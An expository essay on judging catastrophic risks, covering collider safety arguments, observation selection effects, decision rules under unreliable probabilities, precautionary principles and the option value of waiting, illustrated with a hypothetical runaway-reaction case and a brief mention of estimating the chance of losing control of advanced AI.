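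Jaffe and colleagues describe a gap in the argument that arises if a strangelet lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second but eventually decays. Strangelets made in space would then disappear long before they became part of a star, while one made in a collider might still have time to reach ordinary matter. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several such gaps, including some that nobody had considered before. These gaps reduce how much anyone can infer from the survival of the stars, but they don't make a disaster more likely or weaken the theoretical reasons for doubting that RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet.

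The limit also gets weaker as colliders get more powerful, because very energetic cosmic rays are rare. The LHC was due to collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Dar and colleagues calculated that this would reduce the safety margin by a factor of about 53,000, weakening the limit from 2 in a billion per year to roughly 1 in 10,000. They recommended finding a better limit for the LHC.

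Measurements at RHIC later strengthened the case. Ellis and colleagues report that its collisions produced particles in the proportions a thermal model predicts at 1.6 trillion degrees, while a few tens of billions of degrees should be enough to break up a strangelet. They compare making a strangelet this way to producing an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to the iron nuclei in cosmic rays and on the Moon's surface, and the same model described the results. The products' speeds varied at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed when they used the Moon as evidence. The RHIC results therefore partly tested the assumptions behind the safety argument for a larger collider.

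### Why survival can be misleading

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) use an extreme example to show how misleading the Earth's survival can be as evidence. They imagine that vacuum decay destroys a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Anyone still alive would be in an exceptionally lucky region and would look back on billions of years without a disaster. They call this an observation selection effect. It applies to the Sun's survival too, since nobody on Earth would have outlived the Sun's destruction.

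For strangelets and black holes, we can avoid the selection effect by looking at objects whose destruction would have left people alive. None of the other planets has collapsed in the past 4.6 billion years. If one had, astronomers would detect its gravity. Astronomers can also see many stars more than 10 billion years old, and stars should have captured dangerous particles more readily than planets. The selection effect would remain only if the collapse of one object released particles that destroyed others, including the Earth.

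Vacuum decay is harder to rule out because the bubble travels as fast as the light that would reveal it. Nobody could see another region being destroyed before the bubble reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, few regions would last long enough to form a planet that late, so most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and let τ be the average time before a region is destroyed. The share of observers whose planet formed at time t is then proportional to

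f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

Suppose habitable planets were equally likely to form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 1 billion years, observers on the older planets would outnumber those on the younger ones by about 55 to 1. Earth's late formation would then be a remarkable coincidence. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

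The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, so even at that limit, a typical place would have met only about 12 bubbles by now. Hut and Rees effectively assumed fewer than one. On this rough calculation, correcting for selection weakens the limit for RHIC about twelvefold, from 2 in 10²⁶ to between 2 and 3 in 10²⁵. This obvious flaw in the argument makes almost no practical difference because the original margin was so large.

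Tegmark and Bostrom's cruder conversion also covers strangelets and black holes. They reached their limit of one in a trillion per year by assuming that natural collisions cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that a planet's formation date provides no evidence about disasters that strike individual planets. A strangelet can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so planets that form late face no extra risk from earlier strangelets. Kent is right, but his objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy a region before its planets formed. He also disputed the factor of 1,000, writing that under sufficiently cautious assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues' work supports a factor of only 10.

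Selection can also make catastrophes look more common than they are. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) suggests that some catastrophes may have helped intelligent life to evolve. Observers would then find many of them in their own planet's past, even if they were much rarer on a typical planet.

### A layered argument for black holes

The difference in speed matters for black holes too. Giddings and Mangano addressed it in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) with the sequence of arguments outlined earlier.

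The first argument is that a tiny black hole would evaporate. If ordinary particles can combine to form one, quantum mechanics implies that it can break up into ordinary particles again. Its expected lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Physicists widely accept that black holes evaporate, but no experiment has directly detected the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted they would give off.

If the black hole didn't evaporate, it would usually start out with an electric charge, because the quarks that collide to form it are charged. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would slow down as it passed through matter, as any charged particle does. The Earth could stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (a unit particle physicists use for both energy and mass), and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. The speed of black holes made by cosmic rays would then no longer undermine the comparison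 with a collider, and stars like the Sun are still shining.

This argument fails only if the black hole loses its charge without evaporating. But physicists expect both processes to follow from similar quantum principles. If the theory is wrong about evaporation, it is probably also wrong about the loss of charge, in which case the black hole would stay charged and the evidence from stars would apply. Relying on the same theory normally weakens a pair of safety arguments, but here an error that defeats one would probably strengthen the other.

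A stable, neutral black hole remains conceivable. One made by a cosmic ray would probably pass straight through the Earth and even the Sun, so their survival proves nothing about it. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast one trapped inside the Earth could grow. The answer depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity unusually strong:

- If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to grow dangerously large than the solar system is likely to last.
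- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments holds at every distance. Giddings and Mangano also chose cautious assumptions. They used the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They also assumed, against the evidence, that the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another check, but it relies on more assumptions about cosmic rays.

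A more powerful collider needs a new analysis. Physicists have proposed one that would reach 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. A cosmic ray would need about 50 times as much energy to match it as to match the LHC, and cosmic rays that energetic are rarer. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the black-hole analysis for this machine. They calculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and considered astrophysical sources that earlier work had left out. They ruled out the production of stable, electrically charged black holes and used white dwarfs and neutron stars to constrain the production of neutral ones.

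### How low a limit is low enough?

Dar and colleagues' limit amounts to at most a 2 in 100 million chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied this by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues' most cautious limit corresponds to at most 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

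These figures are upper limits rather than estimates of the risk, which may well be zero. Kent argues that if someone offers a limit as sufficient reassurance on its own, the action should still be acceptable when the risk is exactly at that limit. Dar and colleagues claimed that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were 2 in a billion every year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63 percent.

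In an early version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that risk limits as high as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized this, they removed such wording, declined to say what limit would be acceptable, and stressed that their case rested on theory. According to Kent, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the early version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in 2003. Alvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

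Kent compared these limits with British rules on radioactive waste, which cap the risk of killing a handful of people at one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Including future generations could lower it to 1 in 10²².

Standards this strict might rule out much useful research, and Kent concedes that the benefits of an experiment should count. The worked case counts them, and acting there can be justified at a risk far above Kent's limits. But his criticism of RHIC doesn't depend on the strictest standard. He thought that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have considerably lowered the upper bounds on the risk. If so, delaying RHIC to do that work would have greatly increased confidence in its safety.

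### A checklist for natural analogues

Before relying on a natural analogue, an agent should ask five questions.

1. *Was the energy at least as concentrated?* Total energy is a poor guide. As Jaffe and colleagues point out, hitting a baseball involves more energy than a collision between two gold nuclei, but spreads it over a vastly larger volume.
2. *Did the products move at the same speed?* If not, they may have escaped or broken up before they could do any harm.
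3. *Were the surroundings similar?* The natural event must have had the same opportunity to spread, including enough fuel and enough time.
4. *Were there enough trials?* The count should include only events that pass the other tests.
5. *Could anyone have observed a failure?* If a disaster would have killed the observers, its absence from their records proves little.

Suppose the engineers in the worked case discover that their process has happened 10 million times on other planets without a runaway. The risk of acting once is then at most about 3 in 10 million, or 2,400 expected deaths, which is below the 5,000 lives that acting would save. But suppose only one in ten of those events involved products as slow as the engineers' own. The number of useful trials falls to 1 million, and the limit rises to 24,000 expected deaths. The natural record is then no longer enough to justify acting,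 though it doesn't show that acting is dangerous.

An analogue can fail in ways the agent hasn't thought of, so the correction for model error applies to it too. The analogue is most useful alongside a theoretical argument that would fail for different reasons.

### When there is no analogue

Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their limit doesn't cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a particular technology. Artificial intelligence far more capable than people is an example, since astronomers know of no other planet where anyone has built it.

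In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of such a system. He took the name from Compton's reported limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

AI researchers have no agreed theory or equation for turning facts about a system and its safeguards into a probability of losing control, so two companies could calculate very different values without either making an arithmetic mistake. The physicists who studied the atmosphere disagreed about some quantities, but they knew which ones they needed and how to combine them.

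Compton's figure is a poor precedent. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and thought it was far too large.

An unreliable calculation could still be useful if the company published its reasoning so that outsiders could challenge it. A single percentage without that reasoning would be worse than a wide range, because it would suggest precision that nobody has.

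Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk before a physics experiment and involving experts who have no stake in the project. AI companies could do the same without waiting for a theory. They would still have to judge whether a particular system's risk was below the limit, and for now that judgement would rest largely on disputed estimates.

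## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are unreliable

Suppose for now that the agent in the worked case must either act now or never act. The corrected chance of a runaway was about one in a million, but that figure rests on two guesses. Decision theorists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are this unreliable, and the rules don't all lead to the same choice.

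### Maximizing expected value

The standard rule is to pick the action with the best average result. In slightly simplified notation, Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the average for an action a as

U(a) = Σ p(s) × u(s, a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its probability, and u(s, a) is how good the result of action a is in that state. In the worked example, acting would save 5,000 lives but cause about 8,000 deaths on average, so the agent refuses.

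Maximizing expected value weights every outcome by its size and its probability, so it never ignores a risk merely for being small. Over many similar decisions, an agent that follows this rule will almost certainly save more lives than one that doesn't. That argument is weaker for a runaway chain reaction, because an agent that loses once has no later decisions to average over.

The usual complaint is that tiny chances of vast losses determine every choice. If the agent also counts future generations, and this makes the loss a million times larger, the break-even probability falls to one in 1.6 trillion. The engineers' original figure of one in a billion, even uncorrected, is then 1,600 times too high. It would still be too high if acting saved 5 million people instead of 5,000. Hardly any safety argument could meet that standard, because nobody can credibly put the chance of an undetected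 fatal flaw below one in a trillion.

Part of the answer, as with the dropped pencil, is that refusing to act can also carry a tiny chance of vast losses. Suppose that never acting leaves a one-in-two-million chance that everyone dies in some other way that acting would prevent. Acting then adds a net risk of only about one in two million, or about 4,000 expected deaths, so the agent should act.

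The complaint also has less force when the loss is finite. If the agent counts only the 8 billion people now alive, expected value itself sets a cutoff, because a chance below one in 1.6 million of losing them all cannot outweigh 5,000 lives.

### Ignoring chances below a cutoff

An agent could instead treat any chance below some fixed cutoff as zero. Simeone's formula for value at risk, a measure common in finance, works this way. For a cutoff α, the value of an action is

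V(a) = the largest v for which P(u(s, a) ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α

The agent will get this result or a better one with a probability of at least 1 − α. Worse results do not affect the decision, however bad they are.

With a cutoff of one in 100,000, the agent ignores the runaway and acts. With a cutoff of one in 10 million, it treats acting as certain to cause 8 billion deaths, so it would refuse to act even to save a billion people. A milder version of the rule takes the expected value of all outcomes with probabilities above the cutoff, but the expected deaths still jump from zero to 8,000 between these two cutoffs. With a cutoff of exactly one in a million, lowering the corrected chance of 1.001 in a million by 0.2 percent would reverse the decision, and nobody knows the chance nearly that precisely.

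People could hardly live without some rule of this kind, and it prevents threats with no evidence behind them from dominating every decision. The agent also needs less information, only whether a chance is above or below the cutoff. Simeone proves that the agent can do equally well by taking a suitably chosen set of states that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α, then picking the action whose worst result within that set is best. An engineer who designs a dam for the worst flood in 10,000 years does something similar.

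A rule that ignores risks below a cutoff fails when someone divides a risk into smaller ones. Suppose the cutoff is one in two million, so the agent refuses to take a one-in-a-million chance. If it splits the action into ten stages, each with a chance of one in ten million, every stage is below the cutoff, so the agent completes them all and takes the risk it had refused. Applying the cutoff to the whole plan solves this only if somebody can say where the plan ends. A total that includes every similar risk anyone will ever take will exceed almost any cutoff.

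### Using the worst probability in a range

Economists call it ambiguity when an agent can't settle on one probability for an outcome. The agent can instead keep a set Q of probability models that it considers reasonable, and judge each action by the model under which that action does worst:

V(a) = min over q in Q of Σ q(s) × u(s, a)

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the probabilities the agent considers plausible, then picks the option for which that value is highest. Suppose a runaway would kill 8 billion people, and the agent thinks its chance is between one in a billion and one in 10,000. Expected deaths then range from 8 to 800,000. Under this rule the agent uses the 800,000 figure and refuses to act.

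The agent doesn't have to invent a precise number, and if the truth lies somewhere in the range, it knows the worst average result it is accepting. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) uses two conditions from later work by Gilboa and others that help explain the reasoning. If every model in the set favours one option, the agent chooses it. Unless every model favours the uncertain option over a sure result, the agent takes the sure result. In the worked case, models that put the chance below one in 1.6 million favour acting and the others favour refusing, so the agent refuses, with a sure result of 5,000 deaths. But that result is sure only because the worked case stipulates it. In most real decisions, nobody knows exactly what will happen if the agent does nothing.

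The rule's main weakness is that it depends on only one end of the range, so whoever draws up the range effectively makes the decision. If a single pessimist persuades the agent to extend the range to 1 in 100, the count rises to 80 million deaths. If an optimist persuades it to stop at 1 in 2 million, the count falls to 4,000 and the agent acts.

A less extreme version, similar to what decision theorists call the Hurwicz criterion, gives a weight w to the worst end of the range and the rest to the best end. The agent acts only if

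w × 800,000 + (1 − w) × 8 < 5,000

which requires w to be below about 0.6 percent. An agent that gives the worst case just 1 percent of the weight counts about 8,000 deaths, the same as with the corrected probability. With only two possible outcomes, choosing a weight amounts to choosing a single probability from within the range. So the weighted rule brings back the guess that the range was supposed to avoid.

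### Allowing for every model to be wrong

A range of probabilities protects the agent only if it contains the true one. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, in which the agent trusts that the correct model is in its set of models, from misspecification, in which the agent accepts that the correct model may be outside the set. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a decision rule for misspecification, and Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues derived a general form of it from axioms.

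The agent starts with what they call structured models, which have some scientific reasoning behind them. It also considers every other probability model, but gives less influence to those further from the structured ones:

V(a) = min over all p of [ Σ p(s) × u(s, a) + λ × (distance from p to the nearest model in Q) ]

The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. For a single reference model q, it is

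R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) × ln( p(s) / q(s) )

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The parameter λ is the price of distance. A low λ lets distant models affect the decision more, so it suits an agent that strongly fears its models are wrong. With an infinite λ, models outside the set have no influence and the rule turns into maxmin expected utility.

In the worked case, let the reference model put the chance of a runaway at q = one in a million. The minimization has a simple solution, and a possible loss of L = 8 billion lives counts as

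λ × ln(1 − q + q × e^(L/λ)) deaths

When λ is 10 billion lives, the minimum occurs at a model with a 2.2-in-a-million chance of a runaway. That model implies about 17,800 expected deaths. The penalty for departing from the reference model reduces this by about 5,500, so the risk counts as about 12,300 deaths.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also give a version that measures distance differently. In that version, the agent adds the variance of the loss, divided by 2λ, to the expected loss. The table compares the two versions.

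| λ, in lives | Deaths counted, using relative entropy | Deaths counted, using variance |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 100 billion | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| 10 billion | 12,300 | 11,200 |
| 1 billion | 3 million | 40,000 |
| 100 million | 6.6 billion | 328,000 |

This approach lets an agent be cautious about a model without discarding it. The agent can refuse an action that is best under all its structured models, which it can't do under maxmin expected utility. But the formula doesn't determine λ, and the results in the table depend heavily on it. They also depend on the measure of distance. At a λ of 1 billion, relative entropy gives a number of deaths 75 times as high as variance does.

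The agent can also count the same worry twice, because the one-in-a-million figure already allows for a flawed safety argument and a low λ allows for it again. If the agent instead uses the engineers' figure of one in a billion as its reference, the risk counts as about 3,000 deaths at a λ of 1 billion, and the agent acts. It refuses only if λ is below about 930 million.

A more basic gap is that the rule can enlarge a small probability but not a probability of zero, because both measures impose an infinite penalty on any model that gives a chance to an event the reference model rules out. An agent whose only structured model was Bethe's, in which igniting the air is "simply impossible", would count no deaths, whatever value it chose for λ.

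### Precautionary principles and the worst outcome

Lawmakers have approached the same problem through precautionary principles, which come from environmental policy. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the motive was a history of ignored warnings. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, for example, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

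Philosophers have tried to turn these statements into a decision rule. One candidate is maximin, under which an agent ignores probabilities and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked case, the worst outcome of acting is 8 billion deaths and the worst outcome of refusing is 5,000, so the agent refuses. It would refuse even if the chance of a runaway were one in 10⁴⁰.

That can't be right as a general rule. The encyclopedia gives the example of a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and one worth 15 or 5. Under maximin, the agent takes the first option to avoid a 5, even if the circumstances that lead to the 15 are 99 percent likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions, which he took partly from John Rawls:

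1. The agent has no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
2. It cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

The worked case meets the first condition fairly well and the third completely. It probably meets the fourth, since the engineers know how a runaway would happen. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster reports that scholars of precaution seem to agree on this requirement, whatever else they dispute. But the case fails the second condition unless the agent cares little about 5,000 lives. Gardiner's version therefore doesn't require the agent to refuse or to act.

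Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, considers this a general problem with the proposal. The conditions pick out cases so easy that many rules lead to the same choice, which leaves harder cases without guidance. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule can capture precaution. It cites a collection of precautionary practices in navigation that nobody can rank as stronger or weaker versions of one principle.

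Another candidate is minimax regret, which picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. An action's regret is how much worse its result is than the best result any action would have produced in the same circumstances. In the worked case, the maximum regret is 5,000 lives for refusing and almost 8 billion for acting. The agent refuses under both rules, but the rules can differ on which choice is the cautious one. The encyclopedia describes a case by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and a chemical might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

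| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the agent does nothing, because its worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, it adds the chemical, because its regret is then at most 5, while doing nothing could lead to a regret of 7. Hansson defends maximin here, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case. But an agent that does nothing gives up the only action that might save the lake.

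### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the principle should apply only where ruin is possible. By ruin they mean widespread, irreversible harm, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, but hold that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin.

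One of their arguments is about repetition. If a small risk of ruin is acceptable once, it should be acceptable again, and the chance of ruin after n such risks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin, a million actions have a 63 percent chance of causing it, and that chance approaches certainty as the actions continue. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

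The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the risks stay about the same size. If each action were half as risky as the one before, starting at one in a million, the total risk would never exceed two in a million. An agent that maximizes expected value also already counts each small risk in full, so repetition gives it no new reason to refuse. In the worked case, there are 8 expected deaths for every 5 expected lives saved, whether the agent plans one such action or a million. The argument is a much stronger objection to an agent with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000, because that agent would accept all million actions.

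Taleb and colleagues also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, so even the smallest chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. If the harm is infinite, though, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has the same expected harm as a 50 percent chance, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the smaller chance. The agent could solve this by comparing the chances of ruin first and using other benefits only to break ties, but it would then have to let 5 billion people die if that made extinction less likely by one part in 10⁴⁰.

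The principle's limited scope is easier to defend. Taleb and colleagues apply it to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably with unknown effects, but not to small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents they consider local. They argue that an agent can judge whether harm could spread by looking at how the parts of a system connect, even if it can't say what the harm would be. This is useful for an agent that may have overlooked a mechanism, but the agent still needs a causal model, and people can disagree about which model is right. For example, Taleb and colleagues dismiss the worry that refusing modified crops might worsen hunger, because they think hunger has other causes and safer remedies. Someone who disagreed would see serious risks in both planting the crops and refusing them.

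### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, creates a risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. He thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. An agent in the worked case that thinks only about the runaway makes the same mistake, because it ignores the 5,000 people who die if it refuses.

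Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks an unusually crude version. According to the encyclopedia, most versions apply only to severe harm, and case studies of past failures show that the risks of regulating and of not regulating are rarely equal. Taleb and colleagues answer the common objection that even crossing the road is risky by noting that one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill everybody else. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong version, partly because it requires companies to research the risks of their products.

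Some defenders of the precautionary principle would apply it only to threats supported by a minimum amount of evidence. Steel thinks this is inadequate, because a precaution's side effects may meet the same standard of evidence, and the principle would then count both for and against the precaution. His own solution is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

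Suppose the agent in the worked case adopts the rule "avoid any action that might plausibly kill thousands of people". This rule forbids both acting and refusing, so it fails the test of consistency. The rule "avoid any action that might plausibly kill everyone" forbids only acting, so it can consistently justify refusing. Efficiency would then require the agent to look for a less harmful precaution, such as a way to rescue some of the 5,000 without starting a chain reaction.

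Steel's test is an improvement because it makes the agent apply its standard to both options. But the agent's choice between the two rules determined the decision, and the test alone doesn't explain why the threshold should be the death of everyone rather than of half of humanity. The test is also less helpful when both options might lead to extinction, because the agent then has to compare how likely each is to cause it, which requires the probabilities it was trying to avoid using.

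Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, raised a more formal objection in 2006, when he published proofs that certain precise versions of the principle contradict other reasonable requirements. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends these proofs. One version requires an agent to reject whichever of two actions is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and to regard both as acceptable if they are equally likely to cause one. This conflicts with the requirement that, other things being equal, the agent should prefer the action that makes a better result more likely.

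They conflict, for example, when two rescue plans each have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but one has a 90 percent chance of saving 5,000 people and the other has a 10 percent chance. The precautionary rule permits either plan, while the other requirement allows only the better one. A defender can avoid this conflict by letting benefits break ties, and Stewart acknowledges that some may want to. But he also proves a result against a second version of the principle, which has no rule about ties.

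The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson's proofs assume too much, since people mostly want precaution when they can't compare all the probabilities or put all the outcomes on one scale of value. Stewart's proofs allow for both difficulties and still reach a contradiction. His results show that a simple ranking by the chance of catastrophe has unacceptable consequences, even for people who reject precise probabilities, but they don't show that caution is irrational.

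### How much depends on the rule

The table shows what the agent should do in the worked case under several of these rules, for three chances of a runaway. The numbers in brackets are the deaths counted against acting.

| Rule | One in a billion | One in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Act (8) | Refuse (8,000) | Refuse (800,000) |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 100,000 | Act (0) | Act (0) | Refuse |
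| Relative entropy, λ = 10 billion | Act (12) | Refuse (12,300) | Refuse (1.2 million) |
| Relative entropy, λ = 1 billion | Act (3,000) | Refuse (3 million) | Refuse (261 million) |
| Maximin or minimax regret | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The agent refuses at one in a million under every rule except the one with a generous cutoff, but acts at one in a billion under every rule that uses the probability. So an agent willing to use probabilities will usually learn more by checking the safety argument than by debating which rule to follow.

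Expected value with a corrected probability seems the best starting point, because it takes account of both the 5,000 lives and the 8 billion and doesn't depend on how someone divides the action. But its verdict here is narrow, because lowering that probability by 40 percent would reverse it. The other rules are useful checks. If a modest fear of misspecification would turn a recommendation to act into a refusal, the agent should be reluctant to rely on that recommendation.

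### Possibilities that the agent can't describe

All these rules start from a list of things that might happen. A possibility missing from the list adds nothing to an expected value and can't be counted as the worst case under maximin.

An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can add an entry for "something else", which is roughly what the correction for a flawed safety argument does. In the worked case, the agent can describe the result, a runaway that kills everyone, even if it can't describe the pathway, so it can put a value on the result and at least guess at its probability. If the agent can't imagine the result either, it doesn't know whether the missing entry is good or bad, and has nothing to put into any of the formulas.

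Boyer-Kassem thinks one of the most important uses of the precautionary principle is in cases where the possible outcomes are poorly defined. Stewart allows that the list of outcomes may be vague and open to revision, but he doubts that the principle has any interesting use without some account of them. Stewart seems to be right about decision rules, since a rule that responded to wholly undescribed dangers would apply equally to acting and to refusing to act.

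Economists have made more progress on what an agent should do after it discovers a new possibility. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the agent should lower the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Their proposal doesn't determine how probable the new possibility should be, and it applies only once the agent is aware of that possibility.

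Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent whose causal models are all wrong. The agent gives each model M a probability μ(M), acts, and then observes some result o. If π(M, o) is the chance that model M would produce that result, the agent's new probability for M is

μ(M) × π(M, o) / Σ μ(M′) × π(M′, o)

where the sum covers all the models the agent takes seriously. If none of them could have produced the result, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a further set of beliefs to fall back on after such a surprise.

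In their example, a story from colonial India, a governor offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them to collect it. Many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The governor's model didn't account for people breeding snakes, but he could learn from the result. However, the agent doesn't expect to need the fallback beliefs, so they don't influence the original decision, and if the action is irreversible, they come too late to help.

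A wrong model can also go uncorrected forever if the agent's behaviour never tests it. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never finds out that the ritual is unnecessary. An agent that always refuses to act can be in the same position. Each day without a catastrophe fits its belief that refusing prevented one, and it never observes what would have happened if it had acted.

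## Deciding whether to wait

So far the agent in the worked case has had to act now or never. Most real agents can also postpone the action and use the time to check the safety argument. Some of the 5,000 people the action would save will die in the meantime, so the agent needs to know what it could learn by waiting and how many lives that knowledge is worth.

### The value of keeping a choice open

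Economists worked out the basic answer in 1974, when Claude Henry published a paper on irreversible investments and Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied the same idea to the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) gives a short version of the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The owner of some wild land can develop it now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know what the land will be worth developed or wild, but will find out before the later decision.

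Let θ stand for whatever the owner will find out. Let B(1, θ) be the later benefit with development and B(0, θ) the later benefit without it. The option value is

E[ max{ B(0, θ), B(1, θ) } ] − max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] }

where E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The first term is the average result for an owner who learns θ and then chooses. The second is the result for an owner who has to choose using averages alone. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who learns θ can still make the choice they would have made without it. It is zero if the same choice is best whatever θ turns out to be. Waiting therefore has an option value only if the agent will learn something that could change its decision.

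Fisher shows that this is equivalent to a theory of business investment developed by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 to build and would earn $100 this year. From next year it will earn either $150 or $50 every year, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building it now makes an average profit of $100. An owner who waits a year can find out which figure it is and build only if it is $150. That gives a profit of $650 half the time and no loss otherwise, which is worth about $295 today. This is more than the $100 from building now, so the owner should wait.

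This result holds even if the owner is indifferent to risk, because they can use the information if they wait but not if they have already built. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, missed this by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes this kind of option value in its account of cost-benefit analysis for decisions that combine uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

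### A one-year check

Suppose the engineers in the worked case can spend a year checking their safety argument. The check finds 90 percent of flaws and never reports a flaw that isn't there. During that year, 500 of the 5,000 people die.

As before, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of a runaway is 1 in 1,000. If the argument passes the check, the chance that it is flawed falls to about 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths from acting then fall from about 8,000 to about 810, and acting would still save the remaining 4,500 people.

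| Choice | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Act now | 8,000 |
| Never act | 5,000 |
| Check for a year, then act only if the argument passes | 1,300 |

The check will find a flaw only about once in 1,100 times, so the agent will almost certainly act a year late, and the families of the 500 will be able to say that the check found nothing. Waiting is still the right choice, because nearly all of the risk comes from the rare case in which the check does find a flaw.

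A weaker check can be useless. If it found only 40 percent of flaws, expected deaths after a pass would be about 4,800, more than the 4,500 people left to save, so the agent would refuse whether the argument passed or failed. A check has to find at least about 44 percent of flaws before a pass can justify acting.

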